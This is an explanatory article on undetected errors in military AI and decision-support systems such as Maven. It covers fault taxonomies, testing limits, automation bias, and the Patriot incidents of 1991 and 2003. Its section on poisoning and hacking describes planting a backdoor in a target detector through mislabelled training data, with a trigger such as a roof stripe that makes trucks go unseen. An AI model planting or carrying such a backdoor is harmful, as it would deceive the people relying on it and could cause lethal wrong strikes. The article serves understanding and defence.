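# Undetected errors in military AI systems: accident, hacking and data poisoning

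## What counts as an error, an accident and an attack in military AI?

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces use for work that once needed human perception or judgement, such as finding vehicles in aerial photographs or suggesting which unit should attack a target. Some of it is built into weapons. Much of the rest is in decision-support systems, which gather and rank information or suggest actions, leaving the decision to a human. Both kinds sometimes give wrong answers, whether through carelessness, bad luck or deliberate interference by an enemy, and the person using the system may not notice.

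The best-known decision-support system is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the US Department of Defense. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), it shows many streams of data on one map. Image-recognition models put a yellow box around possible targets in drone or satellite video, and people check the labels. The software then ranks the forces that could strike a chosen target, and the user can order the strike from the same screen.

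In 2024 the version of Maven at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. CSIS credits Maven with helping US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran. It also cites army exercises in which about 20 people using Maven matched an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. That comparison covers speed and staffing but not how many of the targets were the right ones, and it implies that far fewer people look at each target. Every US combatant command now uses the system, and Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) describes its spread into supply and budgeting, so an error in it might also be a wrong count of missiles in a depot.

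### Five stages, from a photograph to a decision

A simpler example than Maven shows where things can go wrong. Suppose an army wants software that finds military trucks. Drones take 200,000 photographs of roads, and a contractor's staff draw a box round every vehicle and label it as a military truck, civilian truck, bus or car. Labelling is the first stage, and everything later depends on it because the training program has no other source for what a photograph contains.

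Engineers then train the model, which is a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers. The training program runs a photograph through the function, compares the answer with the human label, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the difference. It repeats this millions of times. Nobody writes a rule for what a military truck looks like. Any rule the model learns is spread across the numbers, so an engineer cannot simply look it up.

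Before the army accepts the detector, testers run it on photographs that they kept back from training and count how often its answers match the labels. Suppose it matches the labels for 98 vehicles in 100. That figure holds only for vehicles and conditions like those in the test photographs. If the contractor's staff mislabelled the same kind of truck in both the training and test photographs, testers will count the detector's mistake as a correct answer.

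In the fourth stage, the detector receives live drone video and returns a box, a label and a confidence score for each vehicle. A targeting tool combines these with the drone's position, the time and a database of what stands at each address, and ranks the results by priority. Finally, an analyst reads the list, checks some entries against the video and sends them to a commander, who decides whether to order a strike.

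### Fault, error and failure

Engineers have standard terms for what goes wrong along such a path. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, treats faults, errors and failures as threats to both dependability and security, so the same terms cover a broken sensor and a break-in. In this scheme, a fault causes an error, which is a wrong part of the system's internal state, and a failure occurs when the system delivers incorrect service. A wrong label on the analyst's screen would already be a failure. When people review or act on an output before it can cause harm, it is more useful to call a defect in the system a fault, a wrong output an error, and the resulting harm or lost function a failure.

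In the invented case, the fault might be a batch of 3,000 photographs in which staff marked farm trucks as military, and the bad rule the model learned from them. The error comes months later, when the detector labels a farmer's vehicle a "military truck", and the failure is the resulting strike on the farmer.

The chain can stop at any step. The bad rule does nothing in a region without such trucks, and a wrong label does no harm if the analyst rejects it. Errors are routine. A detector that mislabels 2 in every 100 vehicles and processes 5,000 a day produces about 100 wrong labels a day, and most of them may be on vehicles that nobody was going to attack.

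*Dependability and its Threats*, by Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, defines the user of a system as another system that interacts with it. If a detector feeds a targeting tool, the tool is the detector's user, and it takes in a wrong label exactly as it takes in a correct one. Maven seems to contain longer chains of this kind. According to a former technology chief of the programme, cited by CSIS, language models can absorb thousands of detections from image-recognition models and pick out patterns over time. A pattern based on wrong detections is a new error, and the officer who reads about the pattern may never look at the detections.

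Under the same definition, a system also fails when it does what its specification asks but the specification was inadequate. If the army's contract specified a truck detector and never mentioned ambulances, a detector that marks an ambulance as a truck has no broken part. The mistake was made in the contract, before any drone flew.

### Accident, poisoning and hacking

An error is accidental if nobody set out to make the system wrong. This definition includes negligence, so it is broader than the everyday word "accident", which tends to suggest that no one is to blame. For example, a manager who skips a test to save a week makes a deliberate and perhaps punishable choice, but if the detector turns out to be faulty, the error is still accidental because the manager did not want that result.

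Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data a model learns from, so that it later gives wrong outputs. It therefore occurs in the first two stages. Hacking here means unauthorised interference with a finished system's software, model, stored records or live data feeds, so it occurs in the last two. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, similarly distinguishes attacks on training from attacks that feed misleading inputs to a model already in use.

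| Stage | How an accident enters | How a deliberate act enters |
|---|---|---|
| Data collected and labelled | Tired staff mark farm trucks as military | Poisoning: an enemy agent on the staff mislabels trucks on purpose |
| Model trained | An engineer loads an old set of labels | Poisoning: the corrupted photographs give the model a backdoor |
| Model tested | All the test photographs date from summer, so nobody learns how the detector does in snow | The backdoor stays hidden, because no test photograph contains its trigger |
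| Model fed live data | The database still shows a barracks that closed years ago | Hacking: an intruder changes coordinates or swaps the model file |
| Output read by a person | A cluttered display leads the analyst to the wrong vehicle | Hacking: an intruder alters the list on the screen |

A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. For example, a poisoned detector might ignore any truck with a yellow stripe on its roof but label every other truck correctly. The stale barracks record is the simplest entry in the table and perhaps the most realistic, since press reports attribute a 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, to outdated intelligence.

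Both accidents and attacks can come from inside or outside an organisation. Sabotage by an agent on the labelling staff is an attack even though the agent is authorised to open the files, because it is as deliberate as a foreign intrusion. If an allied unit's radio jammer cuts a drone's video link by mistake, that is an accident with an outside cause.

Many cases will also combine accident and attack. Suppose an administrator leaves the factory password on the database of sites, and an intruder uses it to move a hospital's recorded location two streets to the east. The intruder made the error deliberately, but the administrator's negligence, though not malicious, helps explain how it got there. An investigator who found only the weak password could easily look no further and call the error an accident.

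### Camouflage and decoys

An enemy can use a decoy to cause an error without tampering with the AI system. Suppose the enemy parks an inflatable tank in a field and the detector labels it "tank". The output is wrong, so it is an error, but the system may have no fault that anyone could repair. The training labels were accurate, the training went as planned, and the video shows what was in front of the camera.

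One way to tell a decoy from a hacked feed is to ask whether a second, independent camera in the same place would have recorded the same object. It would have recorded an inflatable tank, but not a tank that an intruder added to the video after it left the drone. Spoofing, which means sending a false signal that a receiver takes for a real one, is a borderline case. When a transmitter gives a drone a false position, the drone's live data are corrupt but nothing on the ground has changed, so the case fits better with hacking.

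It is also not always clear whether a system that an enemy has fooled was sound. If an inflatable tank would fool an experienced analyst as well, it seems harsh to call the detector defective. But if a detector misses a truck because of a painted pattern that would not fool a human, the pattern has exposed a weakness in the model, even though the enemy altered only the truck. Vassilev and colleagues call attacks through a model's inputs "evasion". Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, writes that the Pentagon projects surveyed for a 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, the watchdog of the US Congress, include AI for counter-camouflage as well as for target recognition.

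### Undetected by whom?

An undetected error is a wrong output that the people relying on it do not recognise as wrong in time to act. Whether an error counts as undetected therefore depends on who knows about it and when. Suppose a targeting tool labels a farmer's truck as military, and an analyst on the night shift notices the mistake and records it in the shift log. The log is not connected to the tool, so the truck is still near the top of the target list at seven in the morning, when the commander opens the list and orders the strike. Although the analyst had detected the error, it was undetected for the commander who acted on it, and it would still count as undetected if a correction arrived at eight.

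Somebody always knows about a planted error, or at least expects it. A saboteur who mislabels trucks in a detector's training data knows roughly what the detector will get wrong, and may be waiting for it. An accidental error may be unknown to everyone, or a clerk may have noticed an outdated address and assumed that someone else would fix it.

### How the Pentagon defines failure

The US military's main policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its glossary defines failure as an "actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality", or an inability to perform as designed. A single list of possible causes includes human error, poor interaction between people and machines, malfunctions and software coding errors. It also includes enemy cyber-attacks, infiltration of the industrial supply chain, jamming,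 spoofing and decoys, and also unforeseen situations.

The Department therefore defines failure by what the system no longer does, regardless of the cause. Under this definition, a coding error and a cyber-attack are the same kind of event, and even a decoy counts, although the system it fools may be working properly. This makes sense for a designer, since a missile that hits the wrong building does the same damage whatever the cause. The definition is less useful to an investigator because it doesn't help distinguish between causes. The list of causes does not include data poisoning. Supply-chain infiltration is the closest item, and a mislabelled photograph would presumably count as human error.

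The glossary defines the harm that the Department most wants to prevent, "unintended engagement", as force that hits people or things the commanders or operators did not mean to target, or that causes unacceptable collateral damage. Only the American side's intent counts, so if an enemy poisoned a detector to make it pick out a school, the strike would still be an unintended engagement. The Department says it aims to reduce the risk of such events to "acceptable levels" while meeting mission objectives, which is a less strict goal than making the risk as small as possible.

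Elsewhere in the directive, the Department does separate the two dangers, repeatedly listing interference by unauthorised parties alongside unintended engagements as something for designers and testers to guard against. But these duties apply to weapon systems, and the directive expressly excludes other autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. It covers a truck detector inside a missile but appears not to cover the same detector in a planning tool, where an analyst and a commander stand between it and any weapon, even if its wrong label leads to the same strike.

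A nearly identical list of causes appeared in the first version of the directive in 2012, before most of the AI it now covers existed. Human Rights Watch (2023) judged that the 2023 text revised the earlier policy without radically changing it. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary about the risks of a hasty update, describing the 2023 text as still the Pentagon's core policy. His office published six questions, including how the new version will prevent friendly fire from AI-enabled systems and whether the Department has assessed efforts by adversaries to deliberately cause or exploit autonomous weapons incidents so that the United States loses access to foreign bases and airspace.

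## Why can a wrong output pass unnoticed, whatever its cause?

A wrong output usually has to get past two checks before it does harm. Engineers test the system before anyone relies on it, and users can question what it shows them. Both checks fail in fairly ordinary ways, which are much the same whether a tired labeller or an enemy agent introduced the fault.

### Test photographs from the same pile

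Testing a detector on photographs held back from training stops it from passing just by memorising its training photographs. But the training and test photographs come from the same drones, roads and weeks, and the same staff labelled them. If a drone took ten pictures of one truck, a random split will probably put some in each set, so the detector is partly tested on a truck it was trained on. A high score therefore mostly shows that the detector works on photographs similar to those it was trained on.

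An Air Force experiment from 2021 illustrates how far performance can drop when conditions change. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports a talk by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, about an experimental target recognition program. The program did well on data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slanting angle. The Air Force then gave it data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was then accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

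The 90% in the headline was the program's confidence in its own answers under the new conditions, not its accuracy before the change. Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm, and did not think the Air Force should give up on AI for finding targets. His account is limited evidence because it gives one general's rough figure without the number of images or the program's name, and image recognition has improved a great deal since 2021. But the problem that caused the drop remains. Defense One quotes Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, who calls such systems brittle and traces the problem to training data with too many images from one viewpoint and too few from others.

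A company building driverless cars can collect more images by sending out more cars with cameras, but an army can't easily photograph Chinese or Russian missile launchers from every angle and in all weathers. Engineers therefore increasingly use synthetic data, artificial images they generate from real ones. This helps with angles and lighting, but if they make the test images the same way, the test will lack whatever the original photographs lacked.

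### What a clean test proves

A detector that makes no mistakes in its test may still have a worrying failure rate. Statisticians have a simple way to calculate how high that rate could be.

If a system's true failure rate is p and its trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chance of failure in the next, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. When testers see no failures, they can calculate a 95% upper bound on p by finding the failure rate that would give this result only 5% of the time, so they set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

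With 3,000 clean trials, the bound is one failure in 1,000. A detector that fails that often would still pass such a test without a mistake about one time in 20. At that rate, if it processes 5,000 vehicles a day, it will produce about five wrong labels a day. A single failure in the 3,000 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6 in 1,000. To show that a system fails less than once in a million uses, testers would need about three million clean trials, and few armies are likely to have that many labelled pictures of anything an enemy tries to hide.

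The bound holds only if the pictures are independent. Suppose the 3,000 pictures are video frames from 30 flights, and haze or low sun, which tends to last for a whole flight, causes the detector's errors. The testers then have closer to 30 trials than 3,000, and the bound rises to nearly 10%. The rule also assumes that the system will meet the same mix of conditions in use as in the test, so testers relying on it would have had no warning of the drop that Simpson described. Nor does it protect against an enemy who deliberately picks a trigger that testers are unlikely to include.

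### A good average and a hopeless case

Most detectors make mistakes in testing, and the army gets an accuracy figure. Because this figure is an average, it can hide a condition in which the detector fails every time.

Suppose that farm trucks with canvas covers make up 1% of the vehicles in a region, and that the detector labels every one of them as a military truck. A test on 10,000 vehicles would include about 100 covered farm trucks, and the detector would get them all wrong. If it made another 100 mistakes among the remaining 9,900 vehicles, its accuracy would be 98%. A detector that spread its 200 mistakes evenly over all kinds of vehicle would get the same score, but the owner of a covered farm truck would face a 1 in 50 chance of a wrong label instead of a certainty.

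Testers could find the problem by counting the results for covered farm trucks separately, but only if somebody thinks of the category first and the test includes enough examples. A random sample of 100 vehicles has a 37% chance of containing no covered farm trucks. By the rule of three, it takes about 300 vehicles to bring that chance down to 5%. Even a sample of that size will contain only about three covered farm trucks, too few for mistakes on them to look like a pattern.

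Testers also can't check every combination of conditions thoroughly. Ten types of vehicle, four seasons, three altitudes and five kinds of terrain make 600 combinations. If 20,000 test photographs were spread evenly over them, each would get about 33, and a perfect score on 33 photographs only rules out failure rates above about 9%. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, studied how the Air Force tests AI and said that a system's users, as much as its developers and testers, define how much testing is enough. That seems right, since the people who fly over a region are more likely than a software engineer to know that its farmers cover their trucks.

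### Confident and wrong

The analyst cannot rerun the tests but usually sees a confidence score beside each label. They may naturally read a low score as a warning and a high score as a sign that the label is correct.

A typical classifier computes a number for each label on a fixed list, then rescales these numbers into scores that add up to 100%. If the object in the picture isn't on the list, the listed labels still share the full 100%, and one of them may get nearly all of it. Engineers call the scores calibrated when they match how often the labels are correct, so that about 90% of the labels with a score of 90% are right. They check this on test data, so calibration, like accuracy, can get worse when conditions change.

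In Simpson's experiment, a user who trusted the scores would have expected about 10 mistakes in 100 detections, but there were about 75. A rule that sent only low-scoring labels to a human for review would probably have let most of those mistakes through.

Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) describes an invented case in which an allied force is driving a T-72, a Soviet-designed tank. The model identifies the tank correctly, but all the T-72s in its training data belonged to the enemy, so it labels this one hostile with 89% confidence. The high score reflects the tank's close resemblance to hostile tanks in the training data and contains no information about who is inside. An analyst who zooms in to check will see a T-72, and may well take that as confirmation that the tank is hostile.

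### War seldom supplies the right answer

In many civilian uses, people eventually find out whether a model was right. A weather forecaster knows by the next evening whether it rained. But an army that fires a missile at a building may destroy the evidence of what was in it, and if the enemy controls the area, the army will not send anyone to look.

The feedback the army does get will also reveal some of the detector's false alarms but very few of its misses. If a farm truck gets onto the target list, a drone may film the strike and someone may notice the mistake. But if the detector leaves a real missile launcher off the list, nobody has a reason to look at that field again, and the miss leaves no record. The army may therefore conclude that the detector rarely misses anything. Worse, if the army counts every vehicle it has hit as a confirmed military truck and adds the pictures to the training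 data, the next model will be trained on the old errors as if they were correct.

Sometimes the military doesn't know whether AI played a part in a strike. According to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, the US Department of War said it was not possible to determine whether AI had played any role in reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024. If so, nobody can use these deaths to judge the software, even if investigators establish who died.

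### An experiment on 9,000 people

People who read a wrong output may accept it because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. The opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject good advice because it came from a machine. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for both in 9,016 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

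The participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They began with five practice rounds, with clear images, no time limit and feedback after each answer. In the ten harder rounds that followed, they had 10 or 7 seconds, and the aircraft's features were partly or entirely hidden. After answering, a participant usually received a suggestion from a "team member", either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, described as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still going through it. The experimenters chose all of this at random, including whether the suggestion was right. The participant could then change or keep their answer.

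People switched their answers in 23% of the rounds with a suggestion. The helper was right at random half the time, so on average it must have disagreed with participants in half of those rounds, however accurate they were. If people rarely switched after the helper agreed with them, then they gave way to its random suggestions in nearly half of all disagreements.

Participants switched most often when the advice came from a well-tested human analyst. When the adviser was still in training, they were more willing to follow the AI than the human. Harder images raised switching on AI advice by about 3.5 percentage points, while describing the AI as extensively tested raised it by only about 1.7 points. Participants who got every practice round wrong switched on AI advice over 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect practice score.

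The study focused mainly on what people already knew about AI. The hypothesis was that novices would distrust it, people with a little knowledge would trust it too much, and those with the most knowledge would fall somewhere in between. The estimates of how often people at each level would change their answers after AI advice fit this fairly well.

| What the authors measured | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
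|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with AI, for example from news or friends | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge, from quiz questions | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience of programming or using AI | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Switching is the right thing to do when the helper is right, so it doesn't by itself show bias, and the paper's accuracy figures are more useful here. Among participants who had done badly in practice, those who knew least about AI were right only about half the time when they switched on AI advice, while those who knew most were right nearly 70% of the time. Background knowledge therefore seems to have helped people judge when to follow the advice.

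These effects are small, and the main regression explains only about 2% of the variation in who switched. The participants were also members of the public with nothing at stake. Horowitz and Kahn reply that fairly junior personnel do the job of identifying aircraft with a decision aid, and that there is no reason to expect them to differ much from the public on this task. Trained analysts would surely do better than the participants, who averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, little better than guessing.

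The experiment may understate the problem in two other ways. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, while a Maven user first sees the video with a yellow box already on it. The helper in the experiment was also wrong half the time, while people who have used a fielded system for weeks and found it right 98 times in 100 have good reason to stop checking. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, describe how trust builds with continued use until people implicitly hand over responsibility and turn their attention to something else.

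Horowitz (2026), writing about AI and nuclear stability, suggests that automation bias may become less likely as people gain knowledge and experience of AI. The 2023 results support this only for people who end up knowing a lot. If an armed force gives AI tools to thousands of officers after a short course, most of them might well move from the left of the table to the middle, where switching was highest.

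### Faster plans, with some wrong ones

More recent US Air Force tests have looked mainly at the quality and speed of AI output. In the DASH-2 exercise in July 2025, AI tools and human staff each planned how to strike a set of targets with given aircraft and weapons. Freedberg's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* reports that the algorithms produced plans about 400 times faster than the humans, but that not all of the plans would have worked. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes officials as delighted with the series of exercises, even though people still had to watch for bad or nonsensical options.

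At 400 times the speed of a human team, the software takes nine seconds to produce a plan that would take the team an hour. If an officer needs ten minutes to check that plan properly, checking takes up nearly all the time, and a commander who wants to go faster can only shorten the check. That makes it urgent to find out how many of the bad plans a tired officer would have approved, which these results don't show.

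Checking is also harder for a plan than for a picture. An analyst can look at a truck and disagree with the label, but to find that a strike plan won't work, an officer may have to redo the fuel calculations. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Air Force general Luke Cropsey says that when the use is narrow, operators still have "a fairly good intuition" about what the results should look like and can check the AI's work against it. By this reasoning, operators of a broader tool will notice fewer of its errors.

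### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented military accidents of this kind happened before modern machine learning. Patriot is a US Army air defence system whose computer tracks and classifies objects in the air so that its crew can shoot down hostile ones. On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission and killed both crew members, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

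In 2004, the British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry into the Tornado's loss. The Patriot's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the crew's screen showed it coming straight at them. The criteria for this class were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, though the crew only needed to worry about those Iraq might have. The battery also sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically, but received no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in what they believed was self-defence. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats and paid little attention to false alarms. Small Wars Journal sums up the inquiry's findings as faults in identification logic, procedures and equipment.

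The software contained a bad rule, and the crew had no evidence that the computer's classification was wrong. The one independent check, the electronic query, seemed to confirm it. Horowitz and Kahn describe the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by an organisational habit of defaulting to the automated settings. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) use Army and Navy air defence incidents as one of three case studies and warn that automation bias can lead knowledgeable users into "crucial and even obvious errors".

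A US Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that the Army had trained Patriot operators to trust the software. This made some sense for the heavy missile attacks the designers expected, when a crew might have no time to do anything else. In Iraq, however, there were few enemy missiles and a huge number of friendly flights. The task force estimated that Patriot units had millions of chances to observe friendly aircraft, so even a very improbable failure could kill someone. By the rule of three, the Army would have needed millions of trials without a failure to rule out one that rare, which was more than anyone could have flown.

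Engineers had written the classification rules that Patriot used in 2003 and could read them. A wrong classification still reached the crew, who believed it. With a trained model, engineers would have had more trouble finding the fault beforehand, but the crew's minute at the screen would have been much the same.

### How much time is there to check?

Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing on September 16, 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. The official notice for what appears to be the same hearing, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists five witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university ethics centre.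 Their concern is well informed, but it is not a measurement of how carefully targeting staff check the AI's output.

Rough arithmetic suggests that the concern is reasonable. The 1,000 targets of the first day of the war in Iran work out at one every 86 seconds, though many people worked in parallel, so each target could have had much longer. If a cell of 20 people, the size that the army tried out in its exercises, had handled all 1,000 in two shifts of ten, each target would have had about 14 minutes of one person's time for everything from checking the video to choosing the weapon. In the case of the school in Minab, Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* blames an obsession with tempo for the failure to compare the old data with recent satellite images.

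Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety researcher, told Democracy Now! that the line between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons is "pretty superficial in practice", because people tend to rubber-stamp what the software recommends. This may go too far as a general claim. The participants in the 2023 experiment, who were amateurs with a few seconds to think, stuck to their own judgment in about half of their disagreements with the helper. Khlaaf's claim is more convincing for a cell that is short of time and has no second source of information.

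*Hands on the Trigger* (2026) is a paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions. The paper accepts that autonomy is valuable for processing data and deciding quickly, but argues that militaries want it most in the conditions where AI models are most fragile and operators are most prone to automation bias. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) goes further and calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states agree on rules and safeguards.

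### Would people do better alone?

Human analysts made plenty of mistakes before they had AI, and many of those went unnoticed too. People get bored after hours of drone video, and they misread maps. According to CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, supporters of military AI say it can find patterns humans might miss and reduce the mental load on staff. The National Academies committee expects users to judge an AI system against how well they did before they had it, which is surely a fairer standard than perfection.

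The comparison can give a different result for rare cases than for the average case. Suppose there are 1,000 vehicles, ten of which are covered farm trucks. As before, the detector is wrong about 20 vehicles, including all ten of these trucks. Suppose also that an analyst working alone would be wrong about 10% of each kind of vehicle, or 100 in total, and that the analyst's mistakes are independent of the detector's.

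| What the analyst does | Wrong labels among 1,000 vehicles | Wrong labels among the ten covered farm trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Works without the detector | 100 | 1 |
| Gives way in half of all disagreements | 60 | 5 or 6 |
| Always accepts the detector's label | 20 | 10 |

The detector greatly reduces the total number of mistakes, and the analyst makes the fewest by always accepting its labels. The two would disagree about 116 vehicles, and the detector would be right about 98 of them, so an analyst who kept a record would reasonably learn to defer to it. But always deferring also raises the number of mislabeled covered farm trucks from one to ten. Anyone who judged the system by its total number of mistakes would see a fall from 100 to 20 and have no reason to look for the group that was now worse off.

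The analyst can avoid most of this by labeling each vehicle before seeing the detector's answer and having a third person look carefully whenever the two differ. If the third person is always right, only two of the 1,000 labels will be wrong, the ones where the analyst and the detector made the same mistake. The real number would be higher, because haze or a good decoy can fool a human and a machine at once. This method also requires one person to look at all 1,000 vehicles and another to check 116 of them again, and armies are buying these systems largely to avoid that work.

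## How do accidental errors arise, and what have they led to?

In the last example, the detector got every covered farm truck wrong. Blind spots like that are usually accidental. They arise when someone trains the model on old or badly labelled data, when the army uses it somewhere new, or when the model learns a coincidence in the training pictures as a rule. Language models add a newer kind of accident, in which they produce false statements that read exactly like true ones.

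### Old records and wrong labels

Each entry in a targeting database describes a site as it was when someone wrote the entry, but the site's use can change later. Suppose that 2% of the sites in a region change use each year and nobody updates the entries. After seven years, about 13% of the entries (1 − 0.98⁷) will be wrong, or roughly 1,300 in a database of 10,000 sites, even if every entry was correct at first. If analysts rechecked every site once every two years, the average entry would be a year old, and about 200 would be wrong at any time.

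Software that ranks targets treats a stale entry the same as a fresh one unless an engineer has programmed it to use the entry's date. Even then, the date shows only the entry's age, not whether it is still correct. In this example, about seven in eight of the seven-year-old entries are still correct, so most warnings based on age would be false alarms, and staff would soon learn to ignore them.

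Labels in training data can also be wrong from the start. Scattered mistakes often do less harm than consistent ones, because correct labels on similar trucks outnumber them. Suppose the contractor's instructions tell staff that any truck with a canvas cover is military. Staff will then mislabel covered farm trucks, and the more carefully they follow the instructions, the more consistent the error will be. A supervisor who checks the labels against the instructions will find nothing wrong.

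### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and the conditions it is used in. A military example is the Air Force program whose accuracy fell to about 25% with a new sensor.

In that experiment the pictures changed, but a shift can do as much damage when the vehicles look the same and only the proportion that are military changes. Suppose a detector correctly identifies 98% of military vehicles and 98% of civilian ones, and that half the vehicles in its test were military. The army then sends it to a region where only one vehicle in 100 is military.

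| Among 10,000 vehicles | Test, half military | New region, 1 in 100 military |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles it labels military | 4,900 of 5,000 | 98 of 100 |
| Civilian vehicles it labels military | 100 of 5,000 | 198 of 9,900 |
| Share of "military" labels that are right | 98% | 33% |

Two thirds of the vehicles the detector labels as military are now civilian. This is not visible in its accuracy figure, because the detector is still right about 98 vehicles in 100. Patriot crews faced a similar problem in the 2003 Iraq war.

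### Shortcuts

Training makes a neural network rely on any feature that predicts the labels, even one that has nothing to do with vehicles. Computer scientists have long illustrated this real problem with a story that is probably a legend. An army trained a network to find tanks in photographs, and it did very well in testing but failed in the field. The photographs with tanks had all been taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

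Suppose an army has 400 photographs of an enemy missile launcher, all taken by satellite in the morning, and 40,000 photographs of empty fields, all taken by drones in the afternoon. Shadows point west in the launcher pictures and east in the others. The rule "shadows to the west mean a launcher" correctly classifies every training picture and may be easier to learn than the shape of a launcher. It also correctly classifies every test picture if the testers chose them from the same collection.

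Once the army uses the model, it will report launchers in every field that the satellite photographs in the morning, and somebody will notice that error quickly. It will also miss real launchers in the afternoon drone pictures, and that error might never be noticed.

A shortcut and a distribution shift often cause an error together. The model learned the false rule about shadows in training, but the rule did no harm until the army photographed an empty field at a different time of day. The hypothetical T-72 case in *Algorithmic Fratricide* is similar, because the rule that a T-72 is hostile caused no errors until an ally drove one.

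### Fluent false statements

Engineers train a language model to predict which words are likely to come next in a text, then adjust it so that people find its answers useful. When someone asks about a ship's cargo, the model produces a likely sequence of words. If the documents it has been given contain the answer, the likely words will usually be the true ones. If they don't, the model may still name a cargo, because a specific answer is what normally follows such a question. Engineers call this a hallucination. Newer models do it less often but still do it.

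For example, an officer planning a route might ask an AI system to summarize 30 reports on a bridge. The summary could state that the bridge carries vehicles of up to 60 tons even though none of the reports gave a weight limit. The officer would have to read all 30 reports to catch the invented figure, and the summary was meant to make that unnecessary.

People seem to check AI output less as they get used to these tools. Defense One (2026) describes Wharton business school research in which users of language models spent less and less time examining the results. They relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". This seems closely related to automation bias.

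### Dhahran, 1991: a third of a second

On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* reported that 97 others were wounded and that no Patriot missiles were fired. The Patriot battery that should have stopped the Scud used conventional software with no machine learning, so investigators could trace the failure to a single calculation. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report to Congress by its watchdog agency, GAO, explains the failure in detail.

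When a Patriot radar picks up something that might be a Scud, the computer calculates where the object should be a moment later and searches only that area, called the range gate. If the object is there, the computer confirms it as a Scud. The computer calculates the gate's position from the object's speed and the time of the last radar detection.

Patriot's clock counted time in whole tenths of a second. To convert the count to seconds, the computer had to multiply it by 0.1, but a binary computer can't store 0.1 exactly. Binary represents fractions as sums of halves, quarters, eighths and so on, and one tenth is 1/16 + 1/32 + 1/256 + 1/512 and so on without end, just as a third is 0.333… in decimals. The computer's registers, the small stores it used for arithmetic, held only 24 bits, so it dropped the rest.

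The loss was about 0.000000095 seconds per tick of the clock. At 36,000 ticks an hour, it added up to about 0.34 seconds over 100 hours (3,600,000 × 0.000000095). GAO's figures show how the error grew.

| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
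| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The last column assumes a missile travelling at about 2,000 metres per second. At 3,750 miles per hour, the speed GAO gives elsewhere for a Scud, the final shift would be about 575 metres. Either shift was large enough for the system to lose the Scud. That happened once the gate had shifted by 50%, after about 20 hours, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

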